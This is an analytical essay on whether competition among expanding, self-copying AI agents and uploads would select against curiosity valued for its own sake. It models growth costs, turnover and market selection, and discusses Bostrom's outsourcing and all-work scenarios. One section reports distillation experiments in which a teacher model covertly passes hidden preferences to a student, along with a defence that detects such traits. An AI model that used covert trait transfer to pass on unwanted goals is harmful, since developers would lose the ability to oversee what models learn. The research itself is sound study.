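# Whether competition among expanding AI agents selects against curiosity valued for its own sake

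## The question and the ideas it rests on

Terminal curiosity is the wish to explore, learn or meet novelty for its own sake. The easiest way to ask whether it could last among AI agents that copy themselves and compete for resources is to compare two lineages of such agents. Both begin settling new star systems with the same technology and the same amount of matter and energy. Agents in the first lineage put everything they gain into making more agents and reaching more stars. Agents in the second put most of their gains into this and spend the rest on exploring because they like it. They survey moons that hold nothing useful and investigate oddities that have no bearing on growth. In both lineages, copies inherit these habits. Which lineage holds more resources after a very long time?

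At first glance, a lineage that only grows should outcompete one that also explores, since a small handicap in growth becomes a large one over many generations. But this assumes that exploring never speeds growth enough to make up for the resources it uses and that the curious agents cannot put it off until later. It also leaves out any law or alliance that might protect them. It is also unclear what losing would mean. Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. The winners may take over the losers' resources until the losers die out, or the losers may survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. A curious lineage that kept a thousand star systems forever could lose in the second sense and still have its curiosity. Bostrom counted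 even this as a disaster, because the fitter agents would use up matter and energy that the others would have put to better use, and he doubted that the losers could hold on to their property in the long run.

### Exploring, wanting to explore, and enjoying it

People tend to treat curiosity as one trait because, in humans, looking into new things usually comes with a wish to do so and pleasure in doing it. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the impulse to investigate, the enjoyment of following it and people's approval of that enjoyment as separate pieces of the brain's machinery. The essay *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* similarly distinguishes between curiosity as something people care about for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution used to bring about certain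 behaviour, and the behaviour itself. It points out that an AI can need the behaviour without coming to care about curiosity as an end.

It helps to distinguish three things, any of which can occur alone. Exploring behaviour is whatever an agent does to find things out. Terminal curiosity is wanting to do this for its own sake. Appreciation is consciously enjoying what the agent finds.

A person who notices an odd patch of ground may dig there out of curiosity and find buried treasure. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes a mind that gets the same result without feeling curious or enjoying the search. It notices from past cases that odd things sometimes turn out useful in ways nobody could foresee, so it adopts a policy of always investigating strange squawking noises, and of investigating discoloured ground when that takes little effort. It is estimating the value of information, which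 is how much better it can expect to do by learning something before it acts.

An agent can have terminal curiosity and never explore if competition is harsh enough. Bostrom considered a struggle in which agents with interests beyond growth survive only by keeping those interests "perpetually suppressed". Such an agent might long to survey every moon in its system but never survey one, because defence uses all its resources. From outside, it looks just like a rival with no such longing. It may eventually discard its curiosity, though. Bostrom (2012) noted in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the goals of advanced AI, that if part of an agent's goals takes a lot of resources to store or process compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference, the agent has a reason to discard that part.

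An agent could have appreciation alone. It might delight in survey records it receives from a sister colony, yet have no wish to look for anything new and never do so. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* makes the related point that a mind that cares about feeling good has no particular reason to tie the feeling to novel things, when it could make itself feel good all the time.

Competition selects directly on how agents use their resources, and only indirectly on their reasons. A desire that uses no resources does not help rivals outgrow the agent that has it. Exploration could therefore be common in a population that has lost terminal curiosity, meaning curiosity valued for its own sake. Terminal curiosity could also persist for a while in agents that never act on it.

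### Goals, kinds of agent and kinds of world

A terminal goal (Bostrom says "final") is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a terminal one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any terminal goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. If this is right, intelligence doesn't guarantee curiosity. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, serve so many terminal goals that very different agents are likely to pursue them. Learning about the world is a good candidate for such a goal, since an agent that cannot predict its surroundings can hardly control them.

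Exploring for that reason is instrumental exploration, and it may look exactly like terminal exploration until the agent has nothing useful left to learn. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* gives the example of a superintelligence that has a billion galaxies and wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It cannot work out the best recipe in advance, so it might use a whole galaxy for a million years to try every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once it expects to gain almost nothing from further trials, it uses all the remaining galaxies to make the best recipe it has found and never tries another.

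In a 2004 paper, Bostrom calls an agent *eudaemonic* if it keeps consciousness and activities that it enjoys for their own sake. His examples of such activities include scientific discovery, humour, art and friendship. A curious agent that also appreciates what it finds is therefore one kind of eudaemonic agent, and most of the literature discusses it only under that wider heading. An unconscious agent with a built-in taste for novelty would fall outside the definition, yet it would use the same resources on exploring. At the other extreme is the *locust*, a term that Carl Shulman, who writes on the far future, used in 2012 for a civilisation that values only its own expansion. A machine that gathers resources to make paperclips is not a locust, because at some point it has to stop gathering and start making paperclips.

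How such agents fare depends on the political order they meet in. Multipolar expansion is growth into new resources by many independent agents with no common authority. A *singleton*, in Bostrom's term, is a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a dictator, a single machine, a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or a shared moral code that included a means of enforcing itself. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, the economist Robin Hanson (2008) argues that the strength of coordination will decide which "personalities" are common among humanity's descendants. In nature, genes coordinate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but they compete beyond that scale.

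### What selection needs

Selection pressure is the tendency of traits that raise growth or survival to become more common in a population. It requires variation, meaning that agents differ in how much of the trait they have. It also requires inheritance, meaning that copies and offspring resemble the agents they come from, and growth rates that differ with the trait.

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) listed the assumptions he needed to predict the behaviour of interstellar colonists from selection. Their values must be diverse or changeable enough for selection to act on, and the colonies must have enough autonomy to act on those values in different ways. The waves of colonisation must start far enough apart to give selection time to act on the colonists at the leading edge. He also assumed that nobody enforces property rights in unoccupied systems, so they go to whoever arrives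 first.

Variation is less certain among software agents than among animals. Bostrom granted that error-correcting codes and repeated checks could make random copying mistakes negligible, and Hanson wrote in an April 1998 e-mail about his colonisation model that it was not clear how much mutation such colonists would undergo. But new types can also arise when agents recombine mental modules, install new capacities or pick up new ideas, any of which can change what they want. Bostrom thought that preventing all of this might require freezing society. Selection can also act without new types if the founders already differ, and Bostrom assumed that some people alive now would, as software, make many copies of themselves and gladly give up leisure to do so.

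Inheritance, by contrast, could be far stronger than in biology. An agent that copies itself exactly passes on its curiosity in full, and a locust passes on its single-mindedness just as fully. Exact copying preserves a trait but doesn't protect its share of the population. If curious agents sometimes have descendants that don't care to explore, the curious share shrinks even when both types grow equally fast, unless at least as many descendants change the other way.

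The remaining condition, a difference in growth, is the hardest to judge. Terminal curiosity slows a lineage only when it leads agents to explore beyond the point where the information is worth the resources used to get it. Even then, how much it slows growth depends partly on the agents' surroundings, which in a society include laws, taxes and what other agents will tolerate. Bostrom insisted that the way a society is set up partly determines which types are fit.

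Curiosity might also fade before selection takes effect. Bostrom observed that if a group can foresee that it will lose the competition because of its pastimes, it may cut back on them well before any rival overtakes it. To an outsider, the result would look the same as selection, but it would happen much earlier.

### How the argument developed, and what Bostrom claimed

Hanson's 1998 paper gave the worry its first formal model, a race for stars that rewards speed. Bostrom extended it in 2004 to uploads, which are software copies of human minds, and discussed competition among many AI systems in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Between those two works, Shulman replied to Hanson that civilisations with better aims could expand almost as fast as locust-like ones, which seek only to expand, and pursue those aims afterwards. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extended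 the worry to competition of every kind. Beren Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) summarises the essay as claiming that agents under enough pressure lose every value that does not raise their fitness and end up as identical maximisers of power. Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether goodness can compete at all, and took locust-like values to be the hardest case. In his own talk that December, Millidge turned the argument around by pointing out that competition produced play and curiosity in animals.

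Bostrom's 2004 paper argues against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, though the paper is easy to mistake for a prediction of doom. On the Panglossian view, evolution has led from unconscious life to minds, language and reason, and culture has since added science and longer lives, so we have good reason to expect evolution to keep leading somewhere desirable.

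Bostrom's first reply was that the past success may have been luck, and that we cannot rule this out from the record of success. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life began, it died out before producing anyone able to wonder about its origin. Observers would still find themselves on one of the remaining planets, looking back on a long run of progress, just as they would if progress had been nearly certain everywhere. The fact that life on Earth has done well therefore does not by itself support the hopeful hypothesis. Bostrom allowed that a close study of the details of evolutionary history might overcome this problem, but he did not attempt one.

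He put more weight on the point that even a trend that was nearly inevitable so far need not continue. Human beings are out of balance with their present surroundings. For example, a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would do well to donate to sperm banks, but few men have that goal. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which was possible only while people reproduced slowly and wanted few children. Uploads could double their numbers in days or less. The ease with which many people now follow their interests may therefore be temporary.

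Bostrom and Millidge reach different conclusions, but both accept that past competition produced traits we value. Bostrom accepted that the dispositions behind play and scientific discovery were adaptive in the human past, but asked why we should be confident that they will stay adaptive when the competitors are no longer animals. Millidge thinks that a theory in which competition strips away all value must have gone wrong somewhere, since competition made creatures like us. That is a fair objection to the claim that competition always destroys curiosity, but it does not answer Bostrom's question. The conditions that made curiosity useful to a young mammal may not hold for software that can copy what another agent has already learned.

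Bostrom argued that if the future rewards agents that drop everything we value, the only remedy is to take control of our own evolution, which only a singleton could do. He saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that the future will reward such agents, and he repeated at the end that we do not know a bad outcome to be the default. He also left open whether anyone should work towards a singleton now, since one of its risks is an oppressive regime that is global and permanent.

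## How a small cost of curiosity compounds

Bostrom took no side on whether the future will reward agents that give up the things they enjoy. Part of the answer can be calculated. If two lineages grow side by side and one gives up a small, constant part of its growth to explore for the sake of exploring, it will fall behind by an amount that depends on how long the growth lasts.

Let the faster lineage grow at a rate g, so that after a time t it holds e^(gt) times what it started with. The curious lineage loses a fraction c of that growth rate and grows at g(1 − c). Dividing the curious lineage's holdings by its rival's gives its odds:

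odds at time t = starting odds × e^(−cgt)

The growth that both lineages share cancels out, so only the difference between their growth rates changes the odds. After n doublings of the faster lineage, however long each doubling takes, the odds are the starting odds times 2^(−cn), so they halve every 1/c doublings. If curiosity slows growth by 1 per cent, the odds halve every 100 doublings, and if it slows growth by 10 per cent, they halve every 10.

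With unlimited time and room to expand, if curiosity slows an agent's growth at all, the curious agents' share eventually shrinks toward zero. If it slows growth by 1 per cent, the ratio of curious to incurious agents falls to about a thousandth of its starting value after 1,000 doublings, and to about 10⁻³⁰ of it after 10,000.

The cost c is the net fraction by which exploring slows a lineage's growth. It equals the share of resources spent on exploring if growth is proportional to what the lineage reinvests and exploring turns up nothing useful. Spending 1 per cent of its gains on exploring then slows growth by 1 per cent. But growth may instead be limited by something else, such as the time it takes to build a factory. The lineage can then explore with resources that would otherwise sit idle, which barely slows its growth. Exploring that turns up something useful also recovers some of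 the resources it uses, which lowers c. If it recovers more than it uses, c is negative and the curious lineage grows faster than one that doesn't explore.

### How many doublings there is room for

Agents can reach only a limited part of the universe, because its expansion carries distant galaxies away so fast that nothing we launch will ever catch them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region we can still influence the "affectable universe".

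Several estimates of the number of stars within reach roughly agree. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that self-copying probes could reach 116 million galaxies if launched at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion if launched at 99 per cent of it. The paper puts the Milky Way at about 250 billion stars. If the other galaxies hold as many on average, the probes could reach roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ stars. Millidge's *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives 1 to 10 billion galaxies, in line with the figure for the faster probes. Arbital's online article *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10²⁰ stars. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that a radio signal sent now would eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, which is an upper limit because no probe can travel faster than light.

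So 10²⁰ is a reasonable round number. It could be too low by a factor of twenty, but that would add only about four doublings.

Growing from one star to 10²⁰ takes about 66 doublings. Once the faster lineage has multiplied its holdings by N, the curious lineage's odds are N^(−c) times what they were. With N at 10²⁰, a 1 per cent cost (c = 0.01) leaves the curious lineage with 0.63 of its starting odds, and a 10 per cent cost leaves it with 0.01. These are rough calculations rather than published estimates, and they treat every star as equally valuable.

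They also depend on where the count begins, because a star system that one agent has just reached is far from full. Arbital estimates that a star surrounded by solar panels could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human-like mind needs about 10¹⁶, so each star could support about 10²⁶ minds. Growing from one agent to fill 4 × 10²⁰ stars would therefore take about 155 doublings, and curiosity would have a cost in the crowded early ones too. Arbital offers the figure for a mind only as a rough standard, so 155 is less certain than 66.

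| Growth given up to curiosity | Doublings until the odds halve | Part of the starting odds left, from one star to 10²⁰ stars | Part of the starting odds left, from one agent to 4 × 10⁴⁶ agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |

A lineage that gives up 0.1 per cent of its growth to curiosity keeps nearly all of its share, however the loss is counted, while one that gives up 10 per cent loses nearly all of its share. The dividing line is around 1 per cent, so it matters a great deal how much curiosity actually slows growth.

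The starting odds also matter, since selection only multiplies them. If curious agents outnumber their rivals a thousand to one at the start of the expansion, a 10 per cent cost over 66 doublings reduces their lead to ten to one, and they would still hold about nine-tenths of the stars. A few rivals among the founders are therefore much less dangerous during the growth phase than the long-run formula implies, because the stars run out before those rivals catch up.

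### Why the doublings may not happen

The model assumes exponential growth, which cannot continue for long in space. Bostrom pointed out in a footnote that even if we colonised in every direction at the speed of light, our resources would grow only polynomially, while an unconstrained population can grow exponentially. Vallstrom (2024) makes the same point from geometry in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. Each settler takes up space, so new settlers have to travel further and further to find room. In a one-dimensional world, a settler could have a hundred children, but on average only one would find a place to go.

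Suppose two lineages spread through separate regions of space, and one is 1 per cent slower. The slower lineage fills a sphere with 99 per cent of the other's radius, and so about 97 per cent of its volume. That ratio stays the same as they expand, so the penalty does not compound. It could become far worse if both were heading for the same stars, because the faster lineage could arrive first and shut the other out.

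The number of generations also depends on the route. In Hanson's model of the race for stars, as Sandberg's *Space races* describes it, colonists settle short distances apart, so a settlement at the far edge has many ancestors. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed sending probes straight from home to every reachable galaxy. On arrival, the probes would build more probes and send them to all the stars of the new galaxy almost at once. Their descendants would claim nearly every star within two or three generations. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output could launch the first wave, assuming that each replicator weighed 30 grams.

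If the curious lineage launched 1 per cent fewer successful probes in each of three generations, it would end with 97 per cent of the settlements it would otherwise have had. If it launched 10 per cent fewer, it would end with 73 per cent. The doubling model gave 63 per cent and 1 per cent, and the difference comes entirely from how many times the reduction applies. Even these losses may be overestimates, because a civilisation that needs hours of sunlight for its launches can spend years of sunlight on curiosity without launching fewer probes.

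Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show that such a project is physically possible, and their calculation includes no rivals. Rivals might destroy probes or race to build launchers, which would make the extra energy matter. Still, the 66 doublings look more like an upper limit on selection during space settlement than a forecast. Much of the compounding would happen earlier, among agents that crowd around one star and can double their numbers in days.

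### Losing share and dying out

A lineage growing into empty space can be outcompeted only in the second of Bostrom's two senses, a shrinking share. If curiosity lowers its growth rate by 10 per cent, a lineage that began with one star holds about 10¹⁸ stars by the time its rival holds 10²⁰. It then has only 1 per cent as many stars as its rival, though still a vast number. That can satisfy someone who wants curiosity to survive somewhere, but it did not satisfy Bostrom, because he cared about what the rest of the stars could have become.

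Curious agents would die out only if their rivals took the resources they already held. Bostrom thought this could happen, though he found it "not at all clear" that the less efficient agents would die out, because they can form alliances. Fitness-maximising agents might steal from the others, in one coup or many small raids, or get governments to pass laws that favour them. Curious agents could steal too, but he thought they would be less productive and so would lose more than they took. Under strict property rights, they might lose out only on resources they did not own at the start.

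In a second simple model, the outcome depends heavily on the rate of this turnover. Suppose agents have taken all the stars and the total no longer grows. From time to time, each system's resources become open to competition because machinery wears out or an owner sells or loses a fight. Each lineage wins systems in proportion to what it puts into competing for them, and the curious lineage puts in a small fraction c less for every system it holds. Each time the whole stock turns over, its odds of winning a system shrink by a factor of about e^(−c). If c is 1 per cent, the odds halve about every 69 turnovers, and a lineage that began with half of 10²⁰ stars would be down to its last star after roughly 4,600.

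If systems change hands every million years, that takes 4.6 billion years. If they change hands every billion years, it takes 4.6 trillion. If owners can hold what they have indefinitely, it never happens. A disadvantage that did almost no harm to the curious lineage during the expansion can therefore still eliminate it afterwards, if holdings are insecure.

### Losing share in a fair market

Curious agents can also lose ground when nobody steals anything. Economists call this process market selection, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley modeled it formally in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). In this kind of model, every trader spends part of its wealth each round and bets the rest on which of several events will happen. Prices adjust so that the winning bets pay out everything the traders staked.

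In each round, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of their savings rates and by the ratio of the shares of their savings that they bet on the event that happened. If they always place the same bets, only saving matters, and the trader that saves a larger share ends up with nearly all the wealth. If one trader spends 1 per cent of its wealth on expeditions in each round, and a rival with the same bets reinvests everything, the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the rival's halves in about 69 rounds, just as in the turnover model.

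If two traders save at the same rate, their bets determine which one grows faster. The trader that divides its money among the events in proportion to their true probabilities grows fastest in the long run, and any rival that persistently bets differently loses its share to that trader. A cautious trader with perfectly accurate beliefs may sensibly prefer safer bets, and it can then lose to a trader with less accurate beliefs whose bets happen to be closer to the growth-maximising ones.

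A curious agent may save less than its rivals, but better bets can make up for this. Suppose an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening. One trader investigates and bets 60 to 40, while another doesn't and bets 50 to 50. Before counting the wealth used up by investigating, the first trader gains about 2 per cent per round on the second over many rounds. If investigating uses up 1 per cent of its wealth each round, the first trader still gains on the second. If it uses up 10 per cent, the first trader falls behind despite knowing more.

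The theory concerns shares of wealth, so in a growing economy the losing trader may still get richer forever. It also assumes that each trader never changes its habits and lives only on its own wealth. Within those limits, it shows that secure property is not enough to preserve a curious lineage's share. Bostrom remarked that nobody today sees a special need to encourage consumption by taxing investment. That is reasonable over a human lifetime, but over thousands of rounds the wealth ends up with whoever consumed least, unless the others found a better way to invest.

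### Copying errors and changes of mind

All of these calculations assume that descendants inherit curiosity, or the lack of it, without change. Random copying errors in software are easy to suppress. Suppose a lineage stores its goals in a million bits and sends nine copies to each star, with each bit having a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in transit. If the receiving machine takes a majority vote on every bit, the chance that a bit comes out wrong is about 1 in 10²⁸. Sending the goals to all 10²⁰ stars would then carry about a 1 per cent risk of even one wrong bit.

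The storage would weigh almost nothing. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a gram of diamond, with two kinds of carbon atom serving as ones and zeros, could hold 5 × 10²² bits, about twenty times one estimate of all the data in the human world. Bostrom added that designers could encrypt a replicator's instructions so that nearly any random change would destroy it. An error would then produce a machine that doesn't work instead of a slightly different competitor, so selection would have no variants to favor.

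But an agent with an exact copy of its original instructions may still come to want different things. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* lists staying faithful to the instructions from home among the requirements for an intergalactic probe, then sets it aside as a computational problem harder to analyse than shielding or navigation. The probe has to build a civilisation when it arrives, and any system that does that will learn, reorganise itself and merge with other systems. Bostrom doubted that even an advanced society could predict how such changes would combine. An agent might also become a fitness-maximiser as it matured, even if it showed no sign of this at the start.

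He suggested safety pacts as one remedy. Before changing itself, an agent gives others it trusts the power to undo the change if they think its earlier self would not have approved. An upload could appoint a copy of itself to do this. A pact is a good defence against a single bad change but probably a weaker one against drift, since each of a thousand small steps could look acceptable to an overseer who had accepted the step before.

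Curious agents can lose ground even if curiosity has no cost. Suppose that at each doubling 1 per cent of them become indifferent to exploring. Over 66 doublings the curious lineage ends up with about half the members it would otherwise have had. Because the others have joined its rivals, even odds become roughly one to three, a worse result than a 1 per cent cost would produce.

Curiosity can persist despite its cost if incurious agents sometimes become curious. Biologists call this effect mutation–selection balance, in which new copies of a harmful trait appear as fast as selection removes them. In the settled universe of the turnover model, if one in a thousand incurious agents becomes curious in each turnover and curiosity has a 1 per cent cost, the curious share stops falling at about 10 per cent. If curious agents also lose their curiosity at the same rate, it stops at about 9 per cent.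 With perfect copying, the curious share would keep falling, because incurious agents would never produce curious ones.

The changes may not run equally in both directions, though. An agent that wants to explore has to gather resources first, and under competition it may spend nearly all its time doing so. It can come to want resources for their own sake, much as a person who saves for years to travel may find that he cannot stop saving. Selection favours agents that have changed in this way because they no longer hesitate over when to stop growing. An agent that shifts from wanting growth to wanting novelty gains no matching advantage, except where novelty happens to help it grow.

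### Descendants that learn from their parents

AI developers already produce one model from another without copying it exactly. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher". Experiments on distillation give some evidence of how well preferences survive this kind of inexact copying, though the preferences tested have been trivial.

The best-known experiments are by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who called the effect subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to favour owls, had it generate sequences of integers, removed anything recognisable, and trained a student model on the rest. The student came to favour owls too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with small open models. They told a teacher in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.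 They discarded every reply containing anything but such numbers and separators, and trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies without the animal prompt. They then asked the student 50 questions, 100 times each.

An untrained student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, a student with the default instructions, which identified it as Qwen, mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent. Nief and colleagues got the highest figure, 97.9 per cent, by identifying the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing.

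The effect depended heavily on the settings. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that takes little compute because it leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small add-on, whose size is called its rank. With the default instructions, the student mentioned wolves 20.8 per cent of the time at rank 8, most often at rank 32, and 22 per cent of the time at rank 256. When they trained all of the model's weights, the effect vanished. It also mostly vanished when the instructions in testing differed from those in training. When a student was trained with its default instructions but tested without any, it mentioned wolves only 12.9 per cent of the time. Nief and colleagues concluded that this is an unstable channel for passing on behaviour.

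Later work makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a quirk of one method. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) summarises an early explanation that the student must start from the same weights as its teacher. Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on families of models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, and preferences still passed across each of these differences. They also found the effect more consistent when the student wrote the text itself and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each word. However, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is substantially weaker than transfer within one model.

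*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds that a teacher's hidden traits show up more clearly in the student as it trains on more of the teacher's output. When a teacher has several such traits, they compete with one another instead of all passing on in full. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same effect of more data in models that handle images as well as text.

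A liking for wolves is very different from a lasting wish to explore, and Nief and colleagues tracked preferences through only one step from teacher to student. But if lineages reproduce by training, inheritance looks real but imperfect. A parent may pass on tastes that nobody meant it to pass on, and may fail to pass on others that it wanted its descendants to have. If each generation passed curiosity to only half of its descendants, one in eight would still have it after the three generations of a direct launch, and about one in a thousand after ten.

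Developers may be able to find and suppress traits that a model picks up from its teacher. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, trained students on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for the weight change that recurred across all of them. This let them recover preferences for particular animals without knowing in advance what to look for, then suppress those preferences with almost no loss of performance on other tasks. Their students shared the teacher's original weights, so the method may not work between unrelated models. Where it does work, a lineage could use it to catch an unwanted taste for growth before it spread, or just as easily to remove its own curiosity.

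## Outsourced minds and work without leisure: the "Disneyland with no children"

A lineage that falls behind because its members like to explore can catch up by changing them. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom described two ways this could happen to uploads. In the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads outsource their abilities until nobody is left to enjoy anything. In the second, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work.

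### Hiring out a mind piece by piece

In the outsourcing scenario, engineers first learn to isolate one ability of an uploaded mind and connect it to parts of other minds. These modules may need training before they can work together. Modules that follow a common standard fit together more easily and so earn more, which pushes the owners of other modules to adopt it.

Uploads then start to buy mental work they used to do themselves. An upload that does its accounts only occasionally doesn't need to keep its skill at arithmetic, because it can rent that skill. Next it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it outsources its judgement too, to a certified executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets to meet them. Each purchase is sensible, but after enough of them little remains of the upload except its goals and assets.

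Some uploads would rather keep their abilities than outsource them. Bostrom compared them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans, and he expected more efficient uploads to outcompete them over time. An upload that enjoys exploring is in the same position. It could buy a survey of a moon for less than it would cost to make one, but it would miss the exploring. An upload that only wants to know what is on the moon loses nothing by buying the survey. Outsourcing therefore removes the pleasure of finding things out well before it removes the wish to know them.

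An upload's wish to learn things for their own sake could last even after the upload has hired an executive module. The module would keep that wish on its list of goals and go on ordering surveys, though perhaps nobody would enjoy reading them. Rivals without that goal would spend the same money on growth.

The outsourcing scenario depends on mental modules working well separately. Bostrom granted that they might not, since a mathematics module might have to be tailored to one particular language module, and both to one executive module. The most efficient bundle could then be about the size of a human mind. But he suspected that minds like ours may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. Once engineers can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data between them, the best design could be a single module or a vast colony of them, leaving no niche for anything like a person.

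He also pointed to the economics of the firm, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase. Firms do work themselves when arranging it with outsiders would cost more. The same reasoning suggests that a mind should keep a task when handing it to a separate module would take more effort than doing it. Following up hunches is a good candidate, because someone who notices an odd rock may need longer to explain to a specialist why it is odd than to go and look at it. This protects curiosity only while explaining is slow, and fast links between modules would speed it up.

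In Bostrom's view, the loss would be that a society of modules could be far cleverer than ours and still contain nobody whose welfare matters. Replacing biological humans with machines would not in itself be the loss, because he thought a mind on silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons. But most of us value a corporation only for what it does for people, however complex it is, and we don't mourn deleted code.

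### Conscious workers with nothing but work

Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario drops the assumption that outsourcing destroys consciousness. In it, the fittest way to live might turn out to be non-stop, repetitive, high-intensity work aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some measure of output. The workers would have experiences, but the world would have lost most of what makes experience worth having.

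In this scenario, curiosity disappears because nobody has time for it. A worker might still want to explore even with no free time, but if that desire is distracting, an employer choosing which workers to copy would do better to pick someone who stays focused on the task.

Some exploration would continue as paid work, because even tiny gains in output probably take research. But nobody would investigate anything unless someone expected the answer to raise output.

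### What the Disneyland phrase leaves out

Bostrom returned to these ideas in *Superintelligence* and gave them their best-known image, a "Disneyland with no children". The passage, which Scott Alexander quoted in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), describes a rich and technologically brilliant society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which no being is conscious.

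"Disneyland with no children" describes a world in which no one is conscious. An agent can seek novelty without being conscious, so such a world could still be full of machines that survey every barren moon. Using the phrase to express a worry about curiosity therefore requires a further assumption.

One could add the claim that exploring matters only if someone enjoys what it turns up. On that view, the surveying machines are no better than cameras left running. Many people probably accept something like this, but it makes the loss of curiosity merely a consequence of the loss of consciousness.

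The other, causal claim is that whatever removes consciousness will also remove the taste for novelty, because both use resources and neither adds to output. This claim is shakier because nobody knows whether consciousness uses any resources beyond those that thinking already needs, whereas exploring past the point of usefulness uses resources by definition. Competition could easily remove the taste for novelty and leave consciousness in place, which is roughly what happens in All-Work-And-No-Fun.

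In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, another passage of the book, Bostrom (2014) asked how the workers would feel. He warned against imagining how we would feel in their place, since engineers could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated economy, the owners of capital would pick whichever mood was most productive. He drew little comfort from the fact that people today mostly report being fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. A level of happiness that helped hunter-gatherers may not help software, and cheerfulness may have spread among our ancestors partly because it advertised good health and standing.

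Bostrom then raised the possibility that joyful minds may be more given to "creative leaps and flights of fancy", which employers might not want in most of their workers. An anxious fixation on getting the job done without mistakes might serve employers better. He claimed only that we don't know this to be false, and he allowed that if people work best in a state of joyful eagerness, an economy of emulations could be close to paradise. But eagerness for an assigned task is not curiosity, and an owner who could set a worker's mood would have good reason to limit the eagerness to the task.

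### How much a copied worker would rest

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gave the most detailed account of how such workers might spend their time. An "em" is a brain emulation, which Bostrom calls an upload. Hanson assumed that brains would remain poorly understood, so engineers could copy a mind and make a limited set of tweaks but could not usefully reorganise it. Bostrom's outsourcing would hardly begin in such a world.

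Hanson still expects fierce competition. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware once people have scanned about 1,000 humans and found about 1,000 useful tweaks. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. These copies would tend to be workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it, and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds that cost little to run.

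A twelve-hour working day leaves some time for curiosity, but most of the work would fall to what Hanson calls spurs, copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and retires or ends by its close. Many of their tasks would take about an hour. A spur costs a half or a third as much as an em that carries on, but it gives up the chance to learn from its task. So most working hours would belong to minds that remember having free evenings but will not have another. If a spur notices something strange, its discovery is lost unless it has time to tell someone.

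Ems would still need rest. Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em* quotes Hanson's figures for human workers, who lose about 0.1 per cent of their mental performance with each minute of work and recover about 1 per cent with each minute of rest. They therefore need about a minute of rest for every ten minutes of work, or roughly a tenth of the working day.

Copying offers ways around the need for rest. Alexander described a surgeon em that sleeps for one night, after which its employer saves a copy. The employer runs the em until it tires, deletes it and restarts from the saved copy, so it never needs a second night's sleep. Holidays can work the same way, or one em can take a holiday every day and each morning provide a thousand copies, which work for 24 hours before the employer deletes them. Every worker then remembers a life of almost constant holiday, although 99.9 per cent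 of the ems are working at any moment.

Leisure that uses this little computing might survive severe competition. If one mind takes a holiday for every thousand that work, the holidays use about 0.1 per cent of the computing, and a lineage that gives up only 0.1 per cent of its growth keeps nearly all of its share while it settles the stars. But very few minds would explore, and the others would only remember exploring. An employer that saved the memory of one especially refreshing holiday and reused it indefinitely would need no new holidays.

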